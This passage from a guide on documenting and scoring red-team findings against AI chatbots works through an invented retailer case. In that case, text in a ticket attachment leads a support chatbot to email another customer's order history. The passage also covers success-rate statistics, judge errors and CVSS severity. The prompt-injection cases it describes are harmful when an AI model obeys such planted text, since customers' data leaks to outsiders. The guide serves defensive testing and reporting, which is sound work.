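6. **Post-exploitation and impact:** what leaked, how far the damage extends and how severe it is.
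7. **Evaluation and reporting:** reproducible scores, and reports for executives, engineers and compliance staff.
8. **Post-engagement and remediation:** fixes, tests and detection rules.

Reporting is the seventh phase, but a finding needs facts from all the earlier phases, so a team that waits until the seventh to take notes will have to reconstruct much of what happened. According to NeuralTrust, version 1.0 of the manual was a draft open for public comment on 1 July 2026, so a team that follows it should cite the version and date.

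Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* ask that reports include the information needed to reproduce, understand and fix the problem quickly. In October 2026 the company introduced two ratings for bounty reports, Complete and Not Complete (Microsoft, 2026). Under its *Copilot Bounty Program*, a complete report of a critical information leak can earn $12,000, and an incomplete one $1,200. An invitation-only programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot earlier that year was less strict, and a low-quality report of such a leak could still earn a quarter of the top award.

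Microsoft's AI red team, which has tested more than 100 generative AI products, uses an ontology (a fixed set of concepts and the relations between them) with five parts: the system, the actor, the attacker's tactics and techniques, the weakness, and the impact. The actor may be an ordinary user with no bad intent. The ontology helps writers check a draft because it separates the weakness from the technique that exposed it. If a report on the retailer describes only a cleverly worded attachment, it includes a technique and an impact but no weakness for an engineer to fix.

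### Identifier, date and system

An identifier stays the same if the team later changes a finding's title, labels or severity. It also lets people discuss the finding in email without describing the attack. The date needs a time and a time zone so that engineers can find the matching entries in their logs.

A finding should list separate version numbers for the chatbot and its model, because either can change without the other. Model providers often offer a name that always points to their newest version, so the team should record the dated version behind it. Microsoft's Copilot programme accepts only vulnerabilities that work on the latest, fully patched version, so a red team that reports several weeks after a test should repeat the attack first.

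The settings can matter as much as the version. The Japan AI Safety Institute's detailed annex lists what a team should collect about the system, including the system prompt, existing defences, deployment environment and API parameters. One such parameter, temperature, controls how random the model's choice of words is. If the finding omits the temperature, an engineer who tests at a lower one may not see the attack succeed.

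The exact system prompt matters because the rule that failed may be a single sentence in it. The main text can give the prompt's version number, with the full wording in an appendix.

The team also has to list anything it changed for the test. The annex says a team may ask staff to switch off monitoring or ignore alerts during an exercise, and the main guide says to have any relaxed defences restored afterwards. An attack that succeeded with the input filter off may not work on a live chatbot with the filter on.

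### Entry point and attacker's access

The entry point is where the attacker's text entered the system and the route it took to the model. At the retailer, the text entered in a ticket attachment and reached the model through the ticket tool, so an engineer can see that the filter on the chat window never received the document.

The access field lists what an attacker would need. In the retailer example, the outsider needed only the public ticket form, but the attack also depended on an employee asking for a summary. The finding should include the employee's request because Microsoft's Copilot programme generally doesn't pay for vulnerabilities "requiring extensive or unlikely user actions". Needing that request hardly weakens this finding, since summarising tickets is an ordinary part of the employee's job.

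A red team often has more access than the attacker it is imitating. It may have read the system prompt or watched the tool logs while it adjusted its attack. If the attack depended on that knowledge, the team should note this in the finding, because an outsider might take much longer to succeed or might fail.

### Expected and observed behaviour

In Microsoft's *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*, a sample report on a Windows flaw gives the expected and observed results in one sentence each. A restricted program should not be able to create a certain kind of link to a location it can't write to, but it did, which is enough to show that something went wrong.

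Chatbots rarely have such a clear specification. Slack and PromptArmor, for instance, disagreed over whether Slack AI had behaved as it should. Microsoft's invitation-only programme asked researchers to explain how they expected Copilot to behave, which reveals such disagreements early.

The expected behaviour in a finding should be based on something the operator has already decided, such as a rule in the system prompt or a policy on customer data. For example, if a retailer forbids its chatbot to disclose one customer's orders to another, its red team can cite that rule. If no rule exists, the team should say that the expectation is its own judgement, and the missing rule may be part of the finding.

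### Transcript, logs and attempts

The retailer's chat transcript would show only an ordinary request and a good summary. The evidence of the attack is in the tool log. To document an indirect injection, the team therefore needs the full text that reached the model, including retrieved documents and tool results, and a record of every tool call the model made.

For manual tests, the Japan AI Safety Institute recommends a proxy, a program that sits between the tester and the system and copies what passes through. For automated tests, it recommends keeping all the logs the tool can produce. A proxy on the tester's side would capture the upload of the retailer's attachment but not what the chatbot did with it later, so the team would also need logs from the retailer's servers. Outside researchers usually can't get server logs. Microsoft asks them for the conversation ID of the chat they are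 reporting.

After a successful attack, the institute also wants screenshots, evidence of how far the effects reached, and the reason the team considers the attack a success. That reason should not depend on the chatbot's description of what it did. Microsoft excludes cases where a model only simulates running code, and a chatbot can also report sending an email that it never sent. The retailer's team should count the attack as a success only if the order history arrives in the outsider's mailbox.

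Automated tools make this check more important. The institute warns that these tools produce many false positives and wants experts to verify possible findings by hand. Microsoft requires extra analysis with any scanner's output. Under its terms of 20 November 2026, people who submit many reports without human review may lose their place in the programme.

The finding should give the number of attempts as well as successes. The annex advises trying the same attack several times because one that fails at first may work later. An engineer who knows that an attack succeeded in six of 20 attempts won't close the report after failing to reproduce it once.

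### The guardrail that failed, and the consequence

For each guardrail layer, an engineer needs to know whether it received the attack, detected it, and could have stopped it. "The guardrails failed" is too vague to act on, because a filter that never received a malicious attachment needs a different repair from one that received it and classified it as harmless. The team should also record guardrails that worked, so that nobody removes them while fixing something else.

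The Japan AI Safety Institute also asks whether the operator noticed the attack. If the red team had asked staff to ignore alerts, the finding should say that nobody tested detection, because an entry of "not detected" would blame staff for following the team's instructions.

The consequence field should name who is harmed. The Copilot programme generally doesn't pay for injections with no security impact on anyone except the attacker, or for attacks that only leak the system prompt. The institute wants fixes even for weaknesses that do no direct harm, because an attacker may use them as a step towards something worse. Both positions are reasonable, since Microsoft is deciding what to pay for and the institute is advising people on how to look after their own systems. An internal red team should record minor weaknesses too, and state when it found no victim.

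The finding then includes labels and a severity rating. Each label needs the edition of the taxonomy it comes from, and the rating needs the name of the method used to assign it. In the Japanese scheme, the managers make the full risk assessment in their final report, so the red team's rating is provisional.

### Cause and fix

Microsoft's rules before 20 October called for reports at the highest quality level to analyze how each part of a demonstration affected the target, and the root cause "to the degree possible". That qualification matters for language models because nobody can yet identify the part of a model that made it obey an attachment. However, a red team can usually find the missing check that allowed the model's mistake to cause a leak.

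The team can test its explanation by changing one condition and repeating the attack. If the retailer's chatbot obeys the same attachment but leaks nothing when it has no access to other customers' tickets, that access is a necessary part of the cause. The annex's example risk scenarios include a similar problem, a mismatch between who may use the model and who may read the documents it draws on.

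The finding should state whether the proposed fix removes the cause or only limits the damage. An access rule that confines the chatbot to one customer's records adds the authorisation check whose absence caused the leak, but it only limits the damage from prompt injection, because text in an attachment can still direct the model. If the report just marks the finding "fixed", the retailer may later give the chatbot a new tool without realising that an outsider could direct its use too.

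OWASP's 2026 advice is to design systems on the assumption that attackers will eventually fool the model. This favours fixes such as the access rule, which holds however the attacker words the request. Engineers can check such a rule exactly, and a model update doesn't weaken it. Retraining and stricter instructions don't offer that assurance.

Fixes aimed at the model are still useful. No access rule would have stopped DPD's chatbot from swearing, because it needed no permission to write text. An injected attachment could also distort the summary that the retailer's employee reads, even if the chatbot opens only records it is allowed to open. In such cases, better training and filters may be the only protection short of removing the feature. Tight permissions also make an assistant less useful to an employee who needs to compare two customers' tickets.

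The Japanese guide lists input filters, measures within the model, output filters and training from human feedback as typical defences for language-model systems. The institute warns that these can't reliably prevent attacks and recommends combining them. The list doesn't include limits on tools or data access, so a red team that chose fixes only from it would miss the best one for the retailer. For a leak or an unauthorised action, the team should first look for a limit outside the model, then add model fixes to make attacks rarer. For forbidden content, it will usually have to start with the model and its filters.

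The institute also recommends dividing the work into emergency, provisional and fundamental stages. The retailer could switch off the chatbot's email tool the same day, then restore it with an employee approving each message, and finally add the access rule. Approval is a weak permanent measure because, as in the GitHub case, people may stop checking what they approve.

### Regression test, detection rule and retest

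According to NeuralTrust, the OWASP manual recommends adding successful attacks, as regression tests, to the automated tests that software must pass before release. Engineers rerun regression tests after each change to check that old faults haven't returned. The manual also pairs each confirmed exploit with a detection artefact, such as a monitoring rule.

The retailer needs two regression tests. The first bypasses the model and, during a task on one customer's ticket, requests a different customer's record from the ticket tool. The tool should refuse every time, so a single failure means the access rule no longer works. The second sends the original attachment through the ticket system and records what the chatbot tries to do. This test needs repeated runs because its results will vary.

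A good detection rule is based on the chatbot's behaviour, because an attacker can reword the attachment. The retailer could raise an alert whenever the chatbot requests the record of a customer other than the one on the ticket. The alert would also warn the retailer of attempts that the access rule blocks.

The Japan AI Safety Institute says to retest by reproducing the attack from the original records once the countermeasures are in place. It also suggests checking the configuration and reviewing documents. These checks matter because an attack can stop working for reasons unrelated to the fix.

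A retest should use the original model version and settings wherever possible. The team should first lift any emergency measure, because if the retailer's email tool were still off, the attack would fail whether or not the access rule worked. The team should also rerun its saved variants of the attack and confirm that employees can still get summaries, since a chatbot that refuses to read any attachment would also pass the security test.

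### Handling the payload

The Japanese guide says that a report on a successful attack should include the actual attack text and the system's response, and the annex adds that describing them helps people understand the risk. The people who repair the chatbot need the attack text, but most other readers don't, and a working attack could reach someone outside the company if managers, lawyers and suppliers forward the report to one another. The institute therefore calls for strict security around the report.

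Red teams usually put the payload in a restricted appendix and describe the attack in the main text by its kind, entry point and effect. The appendix needs a named owner, a list of people who may open it and a deletion date. A hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file, lets a later tester confirm that they have the file the team used. When the team redacts the main text, it should delete the words, because readers may still be able to copy them from under a black box.

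The appendix should also be stored where no AI assistant can search it. Many companies let assistants search their documents and bug reports, and the GitHub case showed that an agent can obey an instruction it finds in a bug report. If a payload is pasted into the retailer's issue tracker, the assistant that an engineer uses to read the finding might obey it.

Personal data needs similar care. Test accounts with invented customers avoid most of the problem, and Microsoft asks Copilot researchers to include the string "MSOBB" in their test accounts' names where possible. If a team reaches real records, it should stop once it has demonstrated the flaw and replace names, addresses and order numbers in everything it keeps. A screenshot of the customer records that Black Lantern's tester retrieved would have leaked them again, and the number of rows and types of field would have been enough to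 document the finding.

Outside researchers face a further restriction. Microsoft requires them to withhold detailed exploit code for 30 days after a fix.

### The retailer's finding in full

All the details below are invented, including the dates and results.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Title** | Text in a ticket attachment can make the support chatbot email another customer's order history |
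| **Identifier and date** | RT-2026-014; 16 November 2026, 10:05 to 12:40 UTC |
| **System and model** | Support chatbot 4.2, test environment with live permissions; model version dated 2 October 2026 |
| **Settings** | System prompt version 31 (text in restricted appendix); temperature 0.7; all filters and alerts on |
| **Entry point** | Document attached to a ticket, which the chatbot reads through the ticket tool |
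| **Attacker's access** | Public ticket form only; an employee must ask for a summary |
| **Payload** | Held in restricted appendix |
| **Expected behaviour** | The chatbot summarises the ticket and does nothing else. Retailer policy forbids disclosing one customer's orders to another. |
| **Observed behaviour** | The chatbot wrote the summary, opened a second customer's ticket and emailed that customer's order history to the outsider. |
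| **Evidence** | Transcript, tool log and received email, in restricted appendix; test accounts only |
| **Attempts** | 20, each in a new session: 6 sent the email, 3 opened the second ticket but sent nothing, 11 only wrote the summary |
| **Guardrails** | The chat filter never received the attachment. The model received the system-prompt rule but did not follow it. The output filter checked only the summary. The email limit allowed the message because the outsider had opened the ticket. No alert fired. |
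| **Consequence** | Anyone who can open a ticket may obtain another customer's order history. Managers to assess business impact. |
| **Labels** | LLM01:2026, LLM02:2026, LLM03:2026; ASI01 (2026 list); AML.T0051.001 (ATLAS data of 16 November 2026); NISTAML.015 (E2025); CWE-1427, CWE-862 (CWE 4.19.1) |
| **Severity** | High (provisional) |
| **Cause** | The ticket tool does not check whether the current task justifies access to a record. The model cannot reliably tell an attachment's text from an employee's request. |
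| **Fix** | Emergency: switch off the email tool. Permanent: limit each session to the records of the ticket's customer. |
| **Regression test** | Request another customer's record during a ticket task; the tool must refuse. Rerun the payload and its variants before each release. |
| **Detection rule** | Alert when the chatbot requests a record belonging to anyone except the ticket's customer |
| **Retest** | 27 November 2026, chatbot 4.3, same model and settings, email tool on. In 20 attempts, the chatbot requested the second ticket 8 times; the tool refused each request and the alert fired. No data leaked. Normal summaries still worked. |
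| **Remaining risk** | Attachments can still direct the chatbot. Review before adding any tool. |

The retest entry would be misleading if it gave only the number of leaks, 0 of 20. The model attempted to follow the instructions in the attachment eight times, and only the access rule stopped it. A reader who saw only the leak count could conclude that the model had learned to ignore the attachment.

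## How often must an attack succeed to count as a finding?

In the retailer's test, the same attachment made the chatbot leak an order history in six of 20 sessions. Mixed results like these are normal with language models, though someone used to ordinary software might call this an unreliable bug or doubt that it is a bug. A red team therefore needs a way to count the results and decide what they prove.

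### Why the same input succeeds once and fails the next time

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. An early pick can change the rest of the reply. Lowering the temperature makes the picks more predictable, but even at zero, tiny differences in a server's arithmetic can change which token is picked when two are almost equally likely.

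The model may also have changed since the last attempt. If a vendor updates a chatbot without announcing it, the tester sees that the attack has stopped working but not why. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT used a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, while the programming agent Codex stayed on the July version. Both versions had the same name, so a tester who recorded only the name could not tell later which one the attack had beaten.

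A longer ticket, a differently worded request from the employee, or a different model setting can also affect whether an attack succeeds. Cisco (2026) tested Grok 4.1 Fast with attacks spread over several turns. Turning on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it replies, cut the success rate by about 45 percentage points in an otherwise identical test.

Software teams usually ask for steps that reproduce a bug every time, but nobody can supply those for an attack that depends on random draws. A second tester can instead reproduce the success rate, which should be about the same with the same attachment, model version and settings. Flaws outside the model can still be reproduced every time. The retailer's ticket tool returns another customer's record whenever the chatbot requests one, so an engineer can confirm on the first try that a check is missing.

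### Attack success rate and its margin of error

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack achieved its stated goal. If the retailer's team rewords the attachment, tries it in 50 new sessions and gets three leaks, the rate is 3/50, or 6%.

Another 50 sessions might easily produce one leak or six. A confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result. The Wilson interval suits small counts like this one:

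(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.06), n is the number of attempts (50), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 2% to 16%. For the original attachment, with six leaks in 20 attempts, the same formula gives about 15% to 52%. The interval accounts only for chance, not for mistakes in deciding which attempts succeeded or differences between the test system and the live one.

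An attacker can usually try more than once, so testers also report success within k attempts, the probability that at least one of k attempts works. The OWASP manual lists this measure as pass@k, according to NeuralTrust. If every attempt has the same chance p and no attempt affects another, the formula is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At a 6% success rate, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 46% of the time (1 − 0.94¹⁰). Because the rate is uncertain, this chance could be anything from 19% to 83%, based on the ends of the Wilson interval. An engineer who tries this attachment ten times has a 54% chance of seeing nothing wrong, which explains many closed bug reports.

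### Why attempts are rarely independent

The formula for k attempts often gives the wrong answer because the chance of success varies from one situation to another. If the reworded attachment works 30% of the time when an employee asks for a detailed summary and never otherwise, and a fifth of employees ask for one, the average success rate is still 6%. But an outsider whose ten tickets all go to the same employee would succeed at least once only 19% of the time, not the 46% the formula gives, because four in five employees are never at risk.

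Published results show the same pattern. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for its July 2026 system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests. In one test, the model operated a computer through its screen and faced 200 attack attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With reasoning on, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. If every scenario had that success rate, about nine would be expected to have at least one success. Instead, all the successes came from one scenario, where the attack worked about 7.5% of the time, so the overall rate doesn't describe any of the scenarios.

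The gap between measured success rates and those expected from independent attempts can grow with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates for an older model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

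Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who studies each refusal and adjusts the next message has a better chance on the tenth try than on the first. But an operator who notices the early failures may block the sender. A red team should therefore measure success within k attempts directly if it can, and report whether each attempt repeated the same text or built on the last one.

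### Who decides that an attempt succeeded

A rule works best when a successful attack leaves evidence outside the model, such as the order history in the outsider's mailbox. Anthropic uses this kind of rule in its web-browsing tests, where a program in each test environment checks whether the injection took effect.

Success is harder to judge when an attack seeks forbidden content, because someone has to decide whether the reply is really harmful. People are slow at this and don't always agree, so large tests often use a second language model as the judge.

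Judges make two kinds of error: they miss real successes, and they count failures as successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how both affect the result. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is:

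TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

In their illustration, attacks on two systems each succeed half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of the replies from each system correctly, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens, for example, if the judge correctly counts 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures as successes on one system, while the corresponding figures for the other are 76% and 16%. A reader of the results would think one system was clearly less safe, even though the two are equally safe.

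Counting failed attacks as successes inflates the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. A hypothetical judge that recognises 90% of successes and miscounts 5% of failures as successes would report a rate of about 6% for an attack that works 1% of the time, and 5% for an attack that never works.

Measured error rates for judges are scarce. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreaking studies rarely check a judge's performance separately for each target model, let alone publish the results. The examples they collected suggest that performance does vary between models. In one study, two judges often mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models. In another, the judge counted replies that contained only a control marker as successful attacks.

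Repeated attempts make grader errors more serious, because a single false alarm is enough to record a defeat. With a 5% false-alarm rate and independent errors, a model that resisted all of 15 attempts would still appear to fail 54% of the time. OpenAI expects its jailbreak results to vary more at high attempt budgets because the model must resist, and the grader must judge correctly, every time. A red team can reduce these errors by having a person check every success the grader reports and a sample of the reported failures.

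### Fixing the success condition first

In three of the retailer's original 20 sessions, the chatbot opened the second customer's ticket but sent nothing. If the team counts those as successes, the success rate rises from 30% to 45%. Either definition is defensible, but a team that chooses after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the rate it prefers. It should write down what counts as a success before the first attempt, and can record partial successes under a separate heading.

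Teams also need to set the number of attempts before testing. A team that stops at its first success, on the third try, could report a 33% success rate for an attack that rarely works.

The condition also has to match the harm the test is about. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published test that reported success rates above 80% for political requests that OpenAI supposedly prohibited. They judged one of the ten requests clearly prohibited, seven borderline and two clearly allowed. Answers to the two allowed requests should not count as successful attacks, even if the judge recorded them reliably.

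### How MLCommons and the laboratories measure it

Maple and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing each system twice. They first give it undisguised requests and grade the replies, then repeat the same requests under attack and measure how far the grade drops. Some systems give harmful answers without any attack, and a plain success rate would count those answers as successful attacks.

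In February 2026 they published this method without scores. They had not yet measured how reliable their automated evaluator was for each type of attack, and an acceptable average could have hidden poor reliability on one type. Leaving out the scores was sensible, because an evaluator can easily make two equal systems look different.

System cards usually report success rates directly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 both include a benchmark of indirect injections from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems. The benchmark's attacks come from public competitions, and its scores show how likely an attacker is to succeed within 1, 10 or 15 attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic also run their own tests.

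| Test | Model | Attempts | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, reported by Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1; 15 | 0.2%; 2.0% |
| Same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1; 15 | 3.1%; 20.0% |
| Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks, reported by OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 15 | 8.5% |
| Same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 27.0% |
| OpenAI's automated attacker, indirect injection | GPT-6 Astra | Average per query | 0.21% |
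| Same | GPT-5.6 Sol | Average per query | 3.77% |
| Anthropic's coding test, automated attacker | Claude Opus 5, reasoning on | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts; 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Anthropic's browser test, professional red teamers' attacks | Claude Opus 5, reasoning on | 10 per scenario | 3.70% of attempts; 11 of 129 scenarios |

The rows for Anthropic's own tests show results without the extra safeguards that the company adds to its products. No attack in the browser test succeeded against Opus 5 when the strongest set of these safeguards was on.

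Success rates per attempt and per scenario can move in opposite directions. In the coding test, Anthropic added a safeguard that inspects tool results before the model acts on them. For another model, Claude Mythos 5, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. The safeguard could therefore seem slightly helpful or slightly harmful, depending on which figure a report gave.

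### Why figures from different tests don't compare

Attack success rates from different model cards are not directly comparable, even when the cards allow the same number of attempts. On a Gray Swan benchmark, one card reports a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts against Claude Opus 5, and another reports 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra. These figures don't establish that Opus 5 is four times as robust, because GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both cards with the same attempt limit and had a rate of 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other.

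The two tests differed in several ways. OpenAI used a larger set of attacks, drawn partly from a later competition, and tested Astra with safeguards on. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through public services that may include some. OpenAI also warns that its figures for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones it first released. The cards don't show how much each difference affected the results.

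Comparisons within one card are more reliable, though they can still be invalid. Anthropic says its results for Gemini 3.1 Pro are not directly comparable with those for the other models, because participants had attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro in the competition that supplied the attacks.

Using a different attacker can change the result even more. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, to three decimal places, in a test that OpenAI built from known injections. OpenAI has since retired that test because recent models all score near the maximum. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that Sol's failure rate against OpenAI's automated attacker was about 0.05% on direct injections and 3.77% on indirect ones. None of these figures is the probability of a breach in a live product.

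Success rates also depend on the setting. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate rose to 78.6% over 200 attempts.

An attack method can look stronger than it is if it gets more tries than the method it is compared with. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported 89% success for one method and 31% for another. The study generated 392 responses to each request for the first method and counted a success if the best one qualified, but generated only one response for the second. A method with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time, so the comparison couldn't establish which method was better.

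They also sent one older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, a set of harmful requests with no attack technique, 50 times each. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attack methods on the same model, with about 50 attempts each. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but much of the attack methods' apparent success may have come from repeated attempts.

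### One success or a measured rate

One confirmed success is enough for a finding, though a low success rate may reduce its severity. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their measurement requirements. If the retailer's chatbot emails a customer's order history to an outsider even once, the ticket tool lacks a necessary check. Requiring a minimum success rate would hide weaknesses like this one, even though an attacker can retry as many times as the ticket form allows.

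The opposing view, that a single success tells an engineer very little about a repair, is right when the repair changes the model's behaviour. Suppose the retailer retrains its model, repeats the reworded attachment 50 times and sees no leaks. If the true rate were still 6%, 50 attempts without a leak would happen about 5% of the time. The Wilson interval for zero in 50 reaches 7%, so the result can't rule out the old rate. The team would need about 380 attempts without a leak to bring the upper limit down to 1%.

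A small change in the success rate can mislead even in a large test. In Anthropic's computer-use test, the success rate against Opus 5 with reasoning off rose from 0.39% to 0.43% after the company added a safeguard. That was one extra success in 2,800 attempts, and Anthropic treats it as noise.

Testing a repair made outside the model takes far fewer attempts. No attack succeeded in the retailer's retest of 20 sessions, but on that result alone, a true success rate as high as 16% would still be plausible. The tool's eight refusals in that retest are better evidence because they show the access rule working as coded.

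## How is severity rated?

The severity of an injection depends on what it leads to, so it can't be rated from the attack's text alone. If the retailer's chatbot could only read one ticket and summarise it, the outsider's attachment might produce a misleading summary. Because the chatbot can also open other tickets and send email, the same attachment gives a stranger someone else's order history.

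The retailer's team rated its finding "High (provisional)" without naming a method. The team could replace that entry with a rating from Microsoft's classification for AI systems, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) or OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), but the three produce different ratings.

### Microsoft: whose data, and who has to click

The Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products, rates severity as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. It uses a table of AI vulnerabilities as a guideline and also considers how easy each flaw is to exploit. Microsoft rates a prompt injection Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any user interaction. It rates the injection Important if the result is the same but a user has to do something, such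 as click a link.

The mildest impact in the table is influence over only the model's output, and its severity depends partly on who sees that output. Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which introduced the scheme in 2023, excluded manipulated replies that only the attacker sees. It gave higher ratings when other users see the reply or when someone uses it to make decisions that affect them.

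The table's wording suggests these ratings for three cases, although Microsoft itself has not rated them this way:

| Case | What the attacker gets | What someone else must do | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity's replica of a customer-service agent | Customer records | Nothing | Critical |
| Slack AI | A key from a private message | Ask a question and click a link | Important |
| The retailer | Another customer's order history | Ask for a summary | Important |

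The retailer's rating would rise to Critical if the chatbot began summarising every new ticket automatically, because the outsider would no longer have to wait for an employee to request a summary. The attachment, the model and its permissions would be unchanged.

Other people use the same words more loosely. Windows Central used "critical" for SearchLeak, a chain of flaws that exposed emails and security codes through Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack required a user to click a malicious link, so it would be Important by the table's wording.

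### Why harmful content gets no level

Microsoft judges harmful content only as in scope or out of scope for investigation. This content includes hate speech, self-harm and inappropriate language, which would cover the swearing by DPD's chatbot. To decide which applies, Microsoft considers how detailed the reply is, whether the information is available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the system.

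Microsoft describes this as an emerging area and says that content issues have no severity ratings "at this stage". The security ratings are also hard to apply to content issues, such as a customer getting a chatbot to swear at him, because they depend on whose data the attacker took and whether anyone had to click. The harm from a content issue depends on the content and who might use it.

A rude poem and usable instructions for a chemical weapon could both be labeled only "in scope". A red team that has to decide which to fix first needs its own scale for rating content, preferably one the operator agreed to before the test.

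### Is a leaked system prompt a vulnerability?

In 2023 Microsoft classed prompt extraction as a vulnerability and rated its severity by how confidential the prompt was. Under its current classification, extracting a service's system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability". OWASP covers such leaks under Hidden Context Exposure, and their severity can range from informational to critical.

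OWASP treats the leak mainly as a way to make other attacks more effective. According to Invicti, a leak is rated critical when it can lead to remote code execution (running the attacker's program on someone else's machine) or large-scale data theft. For example, an attacker who reads a leaked description of a chatbot's tools learns what to ask for.

TecnetOne describes a dispute between Microsoft and the researcher John Russell over what counts as a vulnerability in Copilot. Russell regards any way of manipulating the AI beyond its intended limits as a security concern, while Microsoft requires a clear breach of a security boundary.

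An attack called CoSnitch gives some support to OWASP's view. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the security company Varonis questioned Copilot about itself and used the answers to find a way to steal data. Microsoft patched the flaw as CVE-2026-24301. The patch is also consistent with Microsoft's position, because the flaw allowed data theft rather than only revealing how Copilot worked.

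The two approaches differ most when a team has a leaked system prompt but no further attack. Microsoft would not count the leak as a vulnerability, while OWASP could still record it as informational. An internal red team should record it, like any other minor weakness. If the prompt contains a password, the team should report that as the main finding, because the operator has to replace the password whether or not the leaked prompt counts as a vulnerability.

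### How CVSS 4.0 scores a flaw

CVSS is the common method for scoring flaws in ordinary software. FIRST, a US nonprofit that supports incident response teams, maintains it. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), an analyst chooses values for eleven base metrics. Five describe what the attack requires, such as privileges or another person's participation. The other six describe losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability in the vulnerable system and any other systems affected.

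The result is a number from 0 to 10. To build the scale, FIRST sorted about 15 million combinations of values into 270 groups of similar severity. Experts compared the groups, and FIRST used their answers to rank the groups and give each a score. A combination milder than the worst in its group scores a fraction of a point lower. Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or more Critical.

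For the retailer, the choices might be:

| Metric | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | Network (AV:N) | The outsider uses a public web form |
| Attack Complexity | Low (AC:L) | The chat filter never receives the attachment, so the outsider need not evade it |
| Attack Requirements | None (AT:N) | Debatable, as explained below |
| Privileges Required | None (PR:N) | Anyone can open a ticket |
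| User Interaction | Passive (UI:P) | An employee makes an ordinary request |
| Confidentiality, vulnerable system | Low (VC:L) | Each success exposes one order history |
| Integrity and availability, vulnerable system | None (VI:N, VA:N) | The attack changes no records and interrupts no service |
| All three losses, other systems | None (SC:N, SI:N, SA:N) | The chatbot, tickets and email count as one support system |

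The report should write these choices as a vector string, a standard abbreviation that lets a reader check the score:

CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:P/VC:L/VI:N/VA:N/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N

CVSS then converts the string into six digits, with 0 as the most severe level of each:

1. Access is 1, because the attack works over a network without privileges but needs another person.
2. Complexity and requirements together are 0.
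3. Losses in the vulnerable system are 2, because none is High.
4. Losses in other systems are 2, for the same reason.
5. Exploit maturity is 0, because CVSS assumes active attacks unless someone enters a different value.
6. The final digit compares the losses with the organisation's needs. It is 1, because there is no High loss to combine with a high need.

The lookup score for group 102201 is 5.3. Nothing is deducted, because the leak is already as severe as its group allows on every digit that could be milder. The final score is therefore 5.3, which CVSS classes as Medium.

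### Where prompt injection fits CVSS badly

The metric for attack requirements is hard to apply to a model that behaves randomly. FIRST uses "None" for attacks that work in all or most instances. "Present" covers attacks that depend on conditions outside the attacker's full control, including those that may take several attempts. The retailer's attachment succeeded in six of 20 sessions, so "Present" is arguably the more literal choice.

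OWASP nevertheless chooses "None" in all ten of its worked examples for AIVSS, most of which involve highly unpredictable agents. That seems reasonable for the retailer too, because the outsider can keep opening tickets until one works. But CVSS doesn't settle the matter, and the choice greatly affects the score.

The confidentiality metric is also debatable. FIRST tells analysts to rate an outcome they are confident an attacker can achieve. The team's attack exposed one order history at a time, which suggests Low. High would be defensible if the outsider could repeat the attack for every customer, or if one order history revealed something dangerous about a person.

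| | Attack Requirements: None | Attack Requirements: Present |
|---|---|---|
| **Confidentiality loss: Low** | 5.3, Medium | 2.3, Low |
| **Confidentiality loss: High** | 7.1, High | 6.0, Medium |

Two competent analysts could therefore agree on everything that happened at the retailer, yet one could rate it Low and the other High. Comparing their vector strings would show which metrics they scored differently.

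Vendors and researchers can disagree by even more. In *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the security company Tenable gives a Medium rating to an injection that did not succeed on every attempt. The vendor said it was not a security issue.

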